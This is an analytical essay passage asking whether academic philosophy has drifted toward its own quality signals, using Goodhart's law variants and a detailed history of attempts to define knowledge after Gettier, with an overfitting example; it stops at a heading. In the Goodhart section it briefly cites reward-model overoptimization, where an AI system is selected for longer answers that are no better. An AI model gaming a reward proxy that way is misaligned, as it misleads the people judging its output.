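# Has academic philosophy optimised for its own quality signals, and what would that predict for AI trained on them?

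## How philosophy is judged without an answer key

Academic philosophy is the study of very general questions about knowledge, mind, morality and what exists. Its researchers mostly work in universities and publish in specialist journals. Philosophers have long argued over whether their subject makes progress. Part of that argument is about whether the profession has come to pursue the signals by which it recognises good work at the expense of the understanding those signals once indicated. This question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers who want AI systems to reason well about philosophical questions have to train and test them on human judgements of quality, and any fault in those judgements may pass into the systems.

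The *target* of philosophical work is what it should achieve, whether truth, understanding or better-posed questions. A *proxy* is an observable signal that people use in place of the target, such as an expert reader's approval.

### Why there is no independent check

A chemist can check a predicted melting point by heating the sample, but philosophers rarely have a comparable test. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "conceptual" when nobody has realistic access to the true answer and there is no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question in this sense, unlike whether a given compound causes cancer.

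One result of having no answer key is persistent disagreement. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, cites a 2009 survey that put thirty questions to some 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, about 47% of whom replied. Only one view, realism about the external world, drew more than 80% support, and on 23 of the questions the leading view drew less than 60%. Chalmers also compares two lists of problems from the early twentieth century. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. The comparison is rough, and Chalmers grants that a proper test would need surveys repeated over centuries.

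His account of the mechanism is more useful than the figures. Proofs and experiments start from premises that are very hard for anyone in the field to reject. An argument for a positive philosophical thesis nearly always needs some further premise, which an opponent can usually reject easily by amending their theory. Philosophers agree more readily on what is false. A *counterexample*, an actual or imagined case in which a theory gives the wrong verdict, can refute a definition outright, as Edmund Gettier's cases refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

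The philosopher Robert Cummins thought that intuitive verdicts about cases could not serve as the missing check. Irikefe sets out his reason in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* before attacking it. When Galileo's opponents asked whether the mountains on the moon were artefacts of his telescope, the right response was to point it at something of known size and distance. To test intuitions about knowledge or justice in the same way, we would need some other access to the facts, presumably a finished theory, and anyone who had that theory would no longer need the intuitions.

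Irikefe answers that this standard would rule out eyesight too. An ophthalmologist relies on her own vision to test a patient's, and whoever tested hers relied on theirs. He defends a looser procedure proposed by Jonathan Weinberg and colleagues, extrapolative calibration, which he thinks intuitions can pass. This is a good reply to the claim that armchair knowledge is impossible. It helps less with quality control, because an eye test has a chart that anyone can inspect up close, and philosophy has nothing similar to check answers against.

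### The proxies, and why people trusted them

*Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine* (Beebee, 2025) describes philosophy as a machine: proposals go in, philosophers subject them to objections, talks and refereeing, and published theories come out. Beebee adapts the picture from Alexander Bird's account of science, in which peer review and the replication of experiments both filter for truth. Philosophy has peer review but mostly has no experiments to replicate. She thinks the machine should produce *viable* theories, meaning theories that are reasonably complete, consistent with whatever evidence there is, and plausible by standards that philosophers generally tolerate. She expects almost any topic to have more than one viable theory. Because the community's own standards are part of the definition, a slow decline in those standards would not show up as a decline in the number of viable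 theories.

Five proxies do most of the work, and each began as sensible evidence.

Surviving counterexamples is the best-justified sign of quality, because one sound counterexample refutes a universal claim. A theory that able critics have attacked for years without success has passed a real test, even if those critics can misjudge cases.

The next signal is approval by a *referee*, a specialist who advises a journal on whether to publish a submission. A specialist can spot a fallacy, or an idea that has already been published, that a general reader would miss. The referee doesn't need to know whether the paper's conclusion is true. Cooper and colleagues argue that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, particularly when the evaluator can see the existing arguments. Someone who doubts that anybody will settle whether utilitarianism is correct can still see that an objection about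 infinite utilities is irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of short position texts and had people with relevant expertise rate them from 0 to 1. In one example, four raters gave the same critique of an argument for approval voting overall scores of 0.35, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.29. These scores are close, but there are only four of them, and Cooper and colleagues chose the example for display and acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

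Requiring novelty made sense because a journal that prints what everyone already knows adds nothing to public knowledge. Philosophers can also plausibly claim to have accumulated new distinctions and previously unexplored positions, whether or not they have made progress on the big questions.

A citation records that another researcher, with limited time, found a work worth using or answering. But citation counts don't distinguish between the two, so a paper that everyone cites as a mistake scores as well as one that everyone builds on. The blog post *the slipperiness of significant publication* (2017) dismisses citation counts in philosophy as mostly rubbish, but concedes that departments are under pressure to produce some sort of numbers.

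Finally, philosophy is judged by the prestige of the journal that publishes it. A hiring committee cannot read everything, and its members may know little about a candidate's specialism. If a journal has printed good work for decades, they can rely on the judgement of its editors and referees.

These five checks are not independent. Referees decide what the prestigious journals print, prestige affects what people read, and people cite what they have read. A paper may therefore do well on all five because it impressed two referees.

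### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down when policymakers start to rely on it as a means of control. The popular version runs: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For philosophy, *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the target once people optimise for the proxy. (In the popular version "target" means whatever people aim at, which is the proxy.)

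Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose the proxy M equals the target G plus noise. Selecting for high M then selects partly for high G and partly for favourable noise. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a paper that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. In philosophy, for example, a journal that accepts the papers with the warmest reports will also accept some whose referees happened to share the author's assumptions.

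How much harm this does depends on how the errors in M are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect. But if extreme errors are common enough to follow a power law with a thicker tail than G's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, and the highest scorers become a poor place to look for the best work. We can't directly check which case applies to citations in philosophy, because we can't observe G.

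In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes cases into a region where the old relation between proxy and target no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolating within known data and extrapolating beyond it. Withstanding counterexamples may be a fair sign of insight in a one-line definition, but a poor one when the author has added a dozen clauses, each to block a known case.

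*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of an AI system's answers as an example. Even if informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, thoughtful papers often discuss many objections, but a supervisor who tells every student to add more objections will get longer papers that are no more thoughtful.

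In *adversarial* Goodhart, a second party with different goals exploits the measure. An example in philosophy is an author who cites certain specialists generously because they seem likely to referee the paper.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's regressional variant hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind and that its "adversarial" class is too broad to be of much use. Both objections matter when judging a profession. Any selection process lets in some noise, so it would be odd to accuse philosophy of going wrong because referees sometimes err. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial class includes both people who set out to corrupt a measure and people who merely respond to a reward that somebody else designed badly, and a charge against philosophers has to distinguish the two.

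### Difficulty, drift and gaming

If a literature has grown for forty years and is no closer to answering its central question, the problem may just be hard. The field may also have *drifted*, meaning that what gets selected has unintentionally moved it away from the target. Or authors may be *gaming*, meaning that they deliberately raise the proxy while knowing that this doesn't serve the target.

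Drift can happen without bad faith. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection, in which each generation descends from the survivors of the last, and academic careers work somewhat like that. People whose papers pass review get the posts, train the students and referee the next papers. A taste for a certain kind of paper could spread this way among philosophers who all sincerely think that kind is best.

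In *Universities' Research Imperative*, Haack (2022) recounts from memory a story that illustrates gaming. The first Soviet Five Year Plan set production targets by weight, so a chandelier manufacturer met his target by making heavier chandeliers, and several Moscow ceilings collapsed. Gaming requires a producer who, like this manufacturer, knows what his product is for.

Persistent disagreement cannot by itself decide between these explanations. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members use reflective equilibrium, the method associated with John Rawls. One starts from considered judgements and then looks for general principles that accommodate them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). Every individual in the model was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but the community still seldom converged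 on a small number of them. A field can therefore stay divided even when each member has followed the method fully.

Better evidence comes from comparing people with different incentives, or from checking what happens when the people who select the work change. If the problem is hard, amateurs, writers in other traditions and philosophers who worked before they had to publish in journals should all get stuck in the same places, and their failures should rule out options for good reasons. If the field has drifted, what gets published should shift when editors or hiring committees change, without any new argument that explains the shift.

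Showing that authors are gaming a measure requires evidence of what they knew, such as private admissions or habits that vanish as soon as the rule that rewarded them does. Bibliometric patterns rarely provide this. Fire, in *Goodhart's Law*, reports that researchers across academia have turned to shorter papers with more co-authors, and he concludes that publication and citation counts have become targets. But the same pattern would appear whether some researchers were deliberately splitting up their results or younger ones were innocently copying what successful papers look like. Insincerity is also hard to interpret. Beebee argues that philosophers need not believe a theory to defend it in print, since a well-defended theory is useful to others whatever its author thinks. Privately doubting a paper's conclusion is therefore not gaming, though privately thinking the paper worthless to everyone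 probably is.

The explanations can also combine. Chalmers allows that philosophers may gain more from disagreeing than scientists do, but he doubts that incentives alone explain the difference between the human genome project and the mind–body problem. He suggests that social pressures have more influence when a field is further from data. On that view, philosophy's difficulty comes first and makes drift possible, which seems to be the version of the charge most worth testing.

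### Four questions for any case

1. Did the proxy improve while the target did not? Counting is enough for the proxy: later theories survive more counterexamples, or papers answer more objections. For the target someone has to judge whether the later work explains more than the earlier work did.

2. Does the problem exist only because of earlier papers? A rough test is whether one can explain why it matters to a person who has read none of them. Failing the test is a warning and no more, since technical problems can matter for reasons that take a while to state.

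3. Did the work yield anything used outside the debate, whether in another part of philosophy, another discipline or practical life? A fair count has to include departures. Chalmers notes that philosophical questions tend to leave for a new discipline once somebody finds a decisive method for them, and he names formal semantics as a recent example. Philosophy can lose the credit for its successes that way.

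4. Would the incentives explain the problem's persistence better than its difficulty does? This takes a comparison, for instance with an equally hard problem that does nobody's career any good, or with the same problem after the rewards have changed.

Philosophers disagree about what philosophy aims at and how to measure it, so no set of answers can prove that the field has optimised for its own quality signals. Chalmers takes truth to be the primary aim of much philosophy but also counts understanding and new methods as progress. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes two established conceptions on which nobody can assess philosophical work from its output alone. On the first, if no moral facts determine whether ethical claims are correct, what matters is how people form and refine their commitments. The second, found in a tradition running from Socrates through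 Kierkegaard and Nietzsche, holds that the activity is inseparable from the person doing it. On either conception, a literature with no settled results might be a success.

The unit of assessment is also open to dispute. Ross (2026), in *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, grants that most publications seem to increase disagreement, but suggests looking for progress within small research communities instead of the whole profession. By that measure, many big questions may in a sense already have answers. A critic will reply that drift would produce exactly this kind of agreement within small communities. Chalmers remarks that philosophers do accuse one another of clinging to degenerating research programmes, which survive by being patched, but that the accusation is much harder to establish than it is in science. His preferred explanation is that the inferences scientists use to reject a patched theory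 give weaker reasons for rejecting a philosophical one. Someone who criticises a philosophical literature is also making a philosophical argument, and its premises are as easy to deny as those of any other.

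## Repairing the definition of knowledge after Gettier

The attempt to define knowledge is the standard example of philosophers testing theories against cases. From 1963 onwards, epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, proposed one definition after another to handle the latest counterexample, and their colleagues kept finding cases that the newest definition got wrong. A literature that follows this pattern is a *counterexample-and-repair loop*.

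### Justified true belief and the ten coins

This section is about knowing that something is so, such as knowing that kangaroos have no wings. The justified true belief (*JTB*) definition says that a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* explains, the truth condition excludes mistakes, however certain the believer feels, and the justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Roughly, someone is justified if they have good evidence or have reasoned well.

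In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued in under three pages that these conditions are not sufficient. He thought the same cases refuted two recent versions of the definition: Roderick Chisholm's, which required "adequate evidence", and A. J. Ayer's, which required "the right to be sure". He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that deduction preserves justification: if S is justified in believing P, P entails Q, and S accepts Q because S has deduced it from P, then S is justified in believing Q.

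In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is therefore true, and he is justified in believing it. Yet he does not seem to know it, because his own coins make it true, and he believes it only because he counted Jones's.

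A *Gettier case* is any case like this, in which someone has a justified true belief that philosophers usually judge not to be knowledge. Gettier's second case shows how easy they are to produce. Smith has good but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's Ford is rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true. The same method works with any justified false belief, since one can always use "or" to join it to a guess that happens to be right.

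### One condition after another

Gettier did not suggest a replacement. Many philosophers who answered him kept the three conditions and looked for a fourth, while others dropped justification and built a new definition without it.

The obvious diagnosis was that Smith reasons from the false belief that Jones will get the job. Michael Clark replied along these lines the same year in *Analysis*, the journal that had published Gettier's paper. Turri's *In Gettier's wake* states the resulting definition of knowledge as justified true belief that is not essentially based on any falsehood.

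This is too strict. Bill is waiting for Monica and wondering whether she will wear a scarlet dress. When she comes in, he takes her dress to be indigo and concludes that it isn't scarlet. The dress is actually ultramarine. Bill surely knows that it isn't scarlet, although he inferred this from a false belief. John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat raised this kind of objection to Clark in 1964.

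The condition also seems too lax. Turri imagines a Dr Lamb whose student Linus drives a Lamborghini to campus, shows her the title and lends her the keys. She concludes that at least one of her students owns a Lamborghini. Linus borrowed the car from a cousin with the same name and birthday, but unknown to Linus, the cousin has just died and left it to him. So Dr Lamb's premise that Linus owns the car is true, but she still doesn't seem to know that one of her students owns a Lamborghini. A defender of Clark could reply that she relies on an unspoken falsehood, such as that the name on the title refers to Linus. But this reply makes the problem about strictness worse, because most people who know something also have a false assumption somewhere in the background, and the defender would have to say which of these assumptions are essential.

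Alvin Goldman proposed a more radical change in 1967. On his view, Smith lacks knowledge because the fact that makes his belief true is not causally connected to his believing it. In the simple form that Turri discusses, the causal theory drops justification altogether, and S knows P if and only if P is true, S believes P, and the fact that P causes S to believe it. Smith's future job and the coins in his own pocket did not cause his belief, so the theory correctly implies that he lacks knowledge.

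The causal theory has difficulty with knowledge of mathematics, because it isn't clear that the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 causes anything. It also has difficulty with knowledge of the future, since tomorrow's events cannot cause today's beliefs. And a fact can cause a belief without giving the believer knowledge. Suppose Shep sees a dog in a very good sheep costume and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is a real sheep there, standing out of sight behind the dog. This is an ordinary Gettier case, adapted from Chisholm, and the causal theory handles it. Now suppose that a farmer dressed up the dog to fool Shep, and did so because the real sheep was there. The fact that there is a sheep in the field has now caused Shep's belief, by way of the farmer and the dog, but Shep is no better informed than before.

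In a case that Goldman published in 1976, Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is a barn. He doesn't realise that the neighbourhood is full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. By luck he has looked at a real one, which causes his belief in the ordinary way. Nearly all epistemologists judge that he does not know it is a barn, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although some think the example differs too much from Gettier's to count as a Gettier case.

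Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson had by then proposed a different fourth condition, that the belief have no defeaters, in their 1969 paper *Knowledge: Undefeated Justified True Belief*. A *defeater* is a fact that would leave the person's belief unjustified if it were added to their evidence. The person need not be aware of it. Smith's defeater is that Jones will not get the job, and Henry's is that the area is full of façades, so under this condition neither man's belief is knowledge.

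But some defeaters are misleading. In an example of Turri's, you have just got tenure and you phone your friend Sophia, who believes the news. Neither of you knows that your dean has gone insane and is now certain that you did not get tenure. Your word and the dean's certainty, taken together, would not justify Sophia's belief. The dean's certainty is therefore a defeater, which implies that Sophia doesn't know you got tenure. It seems wrong that a breakdown unconnected to her could deprive her of knowledge.

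The natural amendment is to let further facts cancel a defeater. Once we add that the dean is insane, Sophia's justification comes back, so her belief is "ultimately undefeated" and counts as knowledge. But the amendment readmits the original Gettier cases. Smith's justification is defeated by the fact that Jones will not get the job. If we then add that Smith will get it and that Smith has ten coins in his pocket, these two facts entail that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. The whole set of facts therefore justifies Smith's conclusion, and by this test he knows it. Defenders of the approach needed a way to tell misleading defeaters from genuine ones, which led to a debate that included Peter Klein's *Misleading "Misleading Defeaters"* (1979).

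Robert Nozick's 1981 book popularised a different idea, sensitivity, which Fred Dretske had already explored. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. Smith's belief is not sensitive, because he would still have believed that the successful candidate had ten coins if the candidate had carried nine. Shep's belief is not sensitive either, because the costumed dog would have fooled him even if there had been no sheep behind it. Theories of this kind usually require sensitivity instead of justification.

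The sensitivity condition causes trouble when people draw inferences. Suppose a working thermometer shows 21 degrees and you believe that the room is at 21 degrees. Your belief is sensitive, because if the temperature were different, the reading would be too, and you would believe something else. It follows from your belief that the room is not at 18 degrees with the thermometer wrongly showing 21. But your belief in that consequence is not sensitive, because if it were false, the thermometer would still show 21 and you would still believe it. On this account, you know the temperature and can see what follows from it, but you do not know what follows. Dretske, from whom Turri borrows the thermometer example, accepted results of this kind, but many others thought they refuted the condition. They are also awkward here because Gettier's own argument assumed that justification survives deduction.

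Other philosophers thought that the fault in Gettier cases was luck. Peter Unger proposed in 1968 that knowledge is true belief that is not at all accidental. Critics asked what "accidental" meant, and pointed out that if a guardian angel made all your wishes come true, wishful thinking would be a source of knowledge on this definition. Ernest Sosa in 1999 and Duncan Pritchard in 2005 developed a more definite condition called *safety*. A true belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Henry's belief is unsafe because he could easily have looked at a façade and made the same judgement. Safety also avoids the trouble with the thermometer, because if the thermometer is sound and malfunctions are remote possibilities, your belief that it isn't misreporting 18 degrees could not easily have been false.

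There is no precise way to say how easily a belief would have to go wrong to count as unsafe. Turri also has a case in which he thinks a belief is safe but isn't knowledge. He brings back the costumed dog, but this one follows Shep around, shows itself only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps every other sheep lookalike out of his way. Shep's belief that there is a sheep nearby could not easily have been false. It is also sensitive, because the dog would have stayed hidden if there were no sheep around. Yet Turri thinks it would be surprising if Shep had knowledge here but lacked it when the dog was ordinary. I find this verdict less secure than the one about the ten coins, because one could say that the dog is in effect a sheep detector, and that people learn things from instruments they don't understand.

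Goldman, meanwhile, had moved from causes to reliability, proposing in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman objected that every belief comes from many processes at once. Shep, for example, is using his eyesight, which is reliable, but he is also judging by a misleading appearance, which isn't. Without a principled way to choose between these descriptions, the theory doesn't determine whether his belief is justified.

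### Zagzebski's recipe

Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that many of these failures, which look unrelated, have a single cause. In Feldman's method for constructing Gettier cases, someone deduces a truth from a justified false belief, so the false premise seems to be the problem. Zagzebski's method, which Turri summarises from her 1996 book, doesn't need a false premise.

1. Take any definition on which knowledge is true belief that also meets some condition X. X may be justification alone, or justification with something added.
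2. Suppose that a belief can meet X and still be false. Then there is a possible case in which one does. The believer has done everything that X requires, and only bad luck makes the belief false.
3. Keep the believer and her reasons as they are, and add a stroke of good luck that makes the belief true, without connecting its truth to whatever made it meet X.
4. The belief is now true and meets X, so the definition counts it as knowledge. But it is true by coincidence, and so by the usual verdict it is not knowledge.

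Brian Skyrms had published a case in 1967 that fits these steps well. A pyromaniac takes a match from a box of a brand that has always worked for him. The match is dry and the air is clear, and he believes it will light. By bad luck, this match contains impurities that would stop it from lighting, but by good luck a rare burst of radiation hits it as he strikes it, and it lights. All the evidence he reasoned from is true, and the brand is reliable.

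The recipe works whenever a belief can meet X and still be false, however rarely. If a new clause reduces the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a million, the one case in a million can still be used in step 2. Such a clause makes the next counterexample more elaborate but doesn't prevent it.

The simple form of the recipe doesn't work against some of the repairs, because a false belief could never satisfy them. The causal condition requires a belief to be caused by the fact that makes it true, and a false belief has no such fact. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false, which rules out any false belief that someone actually holds. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, so a false belief isn't safe either. Critics of these theories had to find other cases, such as the scheming farmer and the special dog, in which a belief meets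 the condition in an unusual way. A condition that guarantees truth may therefore still be the wrong condition for knowledge.

One way to avoid Gettier cases is to require justification so strong that it excludes error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two features that these cases share, fallible justification and luck, and the stronger requirement removes the first. But it also rules out nearly all everyday knowledge, since a company president can be mistaken and so can anyone who looks into a field. A strict ban on defeaters also works, because if P is false, its falsity is a fact that defeats any evidence for P, so an undefeated belief must be true. However, under the same strict ban, Sophia doesn't count as knowing about the tenure decision.

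A third possibility is to require that the belief be true *because* the person reasoned or perceived well. This directly addresses the disconnection between justification and truth in step 3. But the definition then depends heavily on "because", and anyone who tries to explain precisely what that word means may have the same difficulty Unger had with "accidental".

Other philosophers did not try to repair the definition. Stephen Hetherington has argued in a series of articles since 1996 that Gettier did not refute JTB. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* describes his position as one of surprisingly few attempts to overturn the usual story. Timothy Williamson's attempt has been much more successful. He gave up on defining knowledge in terms of belief, and his "knowledge-first" programme takes knowledge as the starting point for explaining other things. *The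 maturation of the Gettier problem*, the introduction to papers from a fiftieth-anniversary conference in Edinburgh, treats the problem as a paradigm of twentieth-century conceptual analysis and notes that epistemologists have been moving away from that method in this century.

The recipe bears on whether philosophers came to optimise for a proxy, because it changes how much evidence a definition gains by surviving counterexamples. Once philosophers had the recipe, they could predict that any added condition that still allowed error would fail, even before anyone had thought of a counterexample. If such a definition had survived the published examples, that showed only that no one had yet applied the recipe to it. The recipe is also a general result that came out of the failed definitions, so the decades before 1994 were not simply wasted. Whether the definitions had begun to overfit their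 examples is a separate question, and so is whether the verdicts that step 4 depends on are reliable.

### How much philosophy went into it

The literature was reputedly enormous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to hundreds of articles and sections of books. Robert Shope published a book-length survey in 1983, and Turri, who covers about ten theories, still refers readers to it for other approaches. Turri jokes that Gettier's article, at about 930 words, is the most influential work of philosophy ever published when measured by citations per word.

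The best attempt to measure the share of philosophy involved is *A History of Philosophy Journals* (Weatherson 2022), which analyses 32,261 research articles from twelve English-language journals, from the first issue of *Mind* in 1876 to 2013. Brian Weatherson used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts documents by the words in them. For each article, he gave the model a list of its words and how often each occurred, leaving out very short words and common ones such as "and". He chose to use ninety topics after some experimenting, and the algorithm identified which words tend to occur together. He named the topics after looking at the results.

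The model gives each article a probability for each of the ninety topics. As Weatherson's chapter *The Ninety Topics* explains, he counts an article under its most probable topic, even if that probability is quite low. He also calculates a weighted count for each topic by adding up its probabilities across all the articles. Suppose a paper gets 0.4 for knowledge, 0.3 for justification and small amounts for other topics. It adds one article to knowledge and none to justification in the plain count, but 0.4 to knowledge and 0.3 to justification in the weighted count.

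Weatherson's *Knowledge* topic contains 426 articles, or 1.3% of all articles in the twelve journals, and the weighted count is almost the same. The topic covers scepticism and testimony as well as Gettier cases. In a longer chapter on postwar epistemology, his *Gettier* subtopic has 103 articles, about 0.3% of the total. Weatherson calls the amount of work on Gettier cases surprisingly small, even as a share of epistemology. He adds that it was a large share of epistemology in the early years, into the 1980s, but never as large a share of philosophy as he suspects many people believe.

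These figures are probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. The study leaves out books, edited collections, and two journals that publish a good deal of epistemology, *Philosophical Studies* and *Synthese*. Weatherson also says that some of the main papers on the analysis of knowledge ended up under a separate entry, *Justification*, which covers another 515 articles. Counting every article under both headings would be far too generous, and even then the total would be 941, or just under 3%. The omissions would have to be very large for the profession to have spent most of its time on Gettier cases.

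The subtopic is more revealing about how the work proceeded. Its keywords include "smith", "jones", "barn", "defeater" and "counterexamples". Of the ten articles that Weatherson lists as most characteristic, five have another philosopher's name in the title because they are replies. Saunders and Champawat wrote on "Mr. Clark's Definition", Gilbert Harman on Lehrer, and David Coder on Irving Thalberg's defence of JTB. In 1985 James Mazoue published two or three pages on Nozick's treatment of inference, and Graeme Forbes's reply to Mazoue and Anthony Brueckner came out in the same volume. One would expect short replies from a loop, but also from a healthy debate in which people correct each other quickly, so one cannot tell from the titles alone which it was.

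### Whether philosophers made the problem themselves

A *self-generated puzzle* is a problem that exists only because of earlier philosophical writing and matters only to those who write it. The traditional story about JTB suggests that the search for a definition of knowledge was not such a puzzle. Laurence BonJour claims in a textbook, which Turri quotes with some scepticism, that virtually every serious philosopher of knowledge since Descartes has taken some version of the JTB definition for granted, and many authors trace it back to Plato. If so, Gettier had found a flaw in a definition that people had accepted for centuries.

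Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, finds little support for this story. He examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published between 1899 and 1959. They discuss perception, induction, the sources of knowledge and the difference between knowledge and faith, but they rarely try to define knowledge, let alone list necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Many epistemologists of the period thought that knowing was a mental act of directly grasping an object and therefore different from believing, so knowledge could not be defined by adding conditions to belief. They read Plato as separating knowledge from belief and cited him in support. According to Verhaegh, the shift towards reading Plato as a forerunner of JTB came in the 1950s.

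Bertrand Russell is a partial exception. In 1912 he considered whether knowledge might be true belief validly deduced from known premises. After about two pages, he concluded that knowledge is not a precise concept, so a very precise definition would be misleading.

Verhaegh traces the later programme to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s. Logical positivism held that a factual statement has meaning only if experience can in some way verify it. Ayer had turned this view into a theory of knowledge, and his critics challenged it as one. A search for articles with "know", "knowing" or "knowledge" in the title found 174 in English-language philosophy journals between 1945 and 1962, though not all of them are epistemology. In 1947 Ayer proposed that to know something is, roughly, to have a true belief for which there is good evidence. In 1952 Gilbert Ryle remarked that there was "quite a vogue"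 for such definitions.

The method of cases was also in use by then. In 1952 Norman Malcolm asked his readers to imagine friends planning to walk in a gorge. One of them says the gorge won't be dry, and there turns out to be water. If she had no particular reason, we say that she thought so and was right. If her reason was that it rained three days ago, we are inclined to say that she knew. Malcolm used variations on this case to derive several necessary conditions for knowledge, including confidence. A. D. Woozley, an Oxford philosopher, replied the following year with a counterexample. A nervous student may be quite unsure of her exam answers, but when we see that they are all correct, we still say that she knew them. Gettier wrote his doctoral thesis at Cornell, where Malcolm taught, and acknowledged Malcolm's "dominant influence" on him.

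This conflicts with Weatherson's account, on which Gettier's paper "doesn't advance an existing debate; it starts a debate", and one that took another decade or more to get going. Weatherson even thinks that Gettier in effect introduced the concept of justification, because the journals had contained almost no discussion of justified beliefs a few years earlier. Verhaegh has the better evidence on the origins of the debate. Gettier's opening sentence refers to "various attempts" in recent years to define knowledge, and he cites Ayer and Chisholm. Weatherson's topic model is also likely to miss the earlier debate, since it groups articles by vocabulary, and authors in the 1950s wrote of reasons, evidence and the right to be sure where later ones wrote of justification. Weatherson himself reports that the model went badly wrong on 1950s Britain, where it classified a new, plain style of writing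 as a new subject. His data are more reliable on volume. Most recognisably modern epistemology came after 1963, and half of the articles in his knowledge topic date from 1997 or later.

On either account the project is recent and has a local history, which makes it more plausible that philosophers created the puzzle themselves. Verhaegh adds that Ayer, Malcolm and Woozley debated the conditions for knowledge without tying them to any further goal, such as answering the sceptic, and took a precise definition to be worth having in itself. Someone who shares that assumption can judge whether a repair has improved the definition only by checking whether it fits the cases.

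But the cases are older than the project. Turri reports that the Indian philosopher Śrīharṣa constructed similar ones in the twelfth century to confound his opponents, and that Russell and Alexius Meinong each did so decades before Gettier. So people who had never read Ayer noticed that someone can have good reasons and be right by luck. You can also explain the ten coins in a minute to someone who has read no philosophy, along with why it might matter whether a person who turned out to be right had really known. It is much harder to explain the question of whether a misleading defeater is itself misleading, or why it matters. The demand for a single set of conditions that fits every imaginable case seems to be new in the twentieth century.

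The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends even that demand. It argues that, although Gettier cases are rare, we can't say JTB is near enough correct in ordinary situations without saying what makes a situation ordinary, and that requires knowing what sets Gettier cases apart. This is a fair reason to want some account of the difference, but a weaker reason to expect a short list of necessary and sufficient conditions to provide one. Russell had already given his grounds for doubting that any such list exists.

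## Did the repairs overfit the examples?

If Russell was right, the philosophers who kept adding conditions were fitting their definitions to a list of examples, and improving the fit was not progress towards anything else. Statisticians call a similar mistake *overfitting*, which means fitting a theory so closely to the available data, including its errors, that it fails on new data.

### A spring and a misread ruler

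Suppose a spring stretches 2 cm for every kilogram hung on it. A student hangs weights of 1 to 5 kg from it and measures the stretch, but at 3 kg she misreads the ruler and writes down 9 cm instead of 6. She then looks for a formula that gives the stretch y for a weight x.

She could use the straight line closest to her five readings overall, y = 2x + 0.6. Or she could use a polynomial, a formula built from powers of x. One with powers up to x⁴ has five adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through all five readings. She then tests both formulas on a 6 kg weight.

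| Weight (kg) | Reading (cm) | Straight line | Curve through every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 (misread) | 6.6 | 9 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.6 | 10 |
| 6 (new) | 12 | 12.6 | 42 |

The curve passes through all five old readings but misses the new one by 30 cm. Its formula is y = 2x + ¾(x−1)(x−2)(x−4)(x−5). The second term is zero at the four weights she measured correctly and 3 at the one she misread, but it grows very quickly beyond 5 kg.

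Suppose she adds the sixth reading and fits a new curve through all six. The old curve implied that a 7 kg weight would stretch the spring by 149 cm, while the new one implies that the same weight would shorten it by 31 cm. A straight line fitted to the same six readings gives a stretch of 14.2 cm, and the right answer is 14 cm.

The line also helps her find the mistake. It misses the 3 kg reading in the table by 2.4 cm and none of the other old readings by more than 0.6 cm, so she has a reason to repeat the 3 kg measurement. The curve goes through every reading, so none of them looks odd.

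The *degrees of freedom* of a theory are its adjustable parts. The line has two and the first curve has five. The more a theory has, the more easily it fits any data, including bad data. Williamson (2024) argues in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* that philosophers have often chosen theories with more degrees of freedom, like the curve.

### From readings to verdicts

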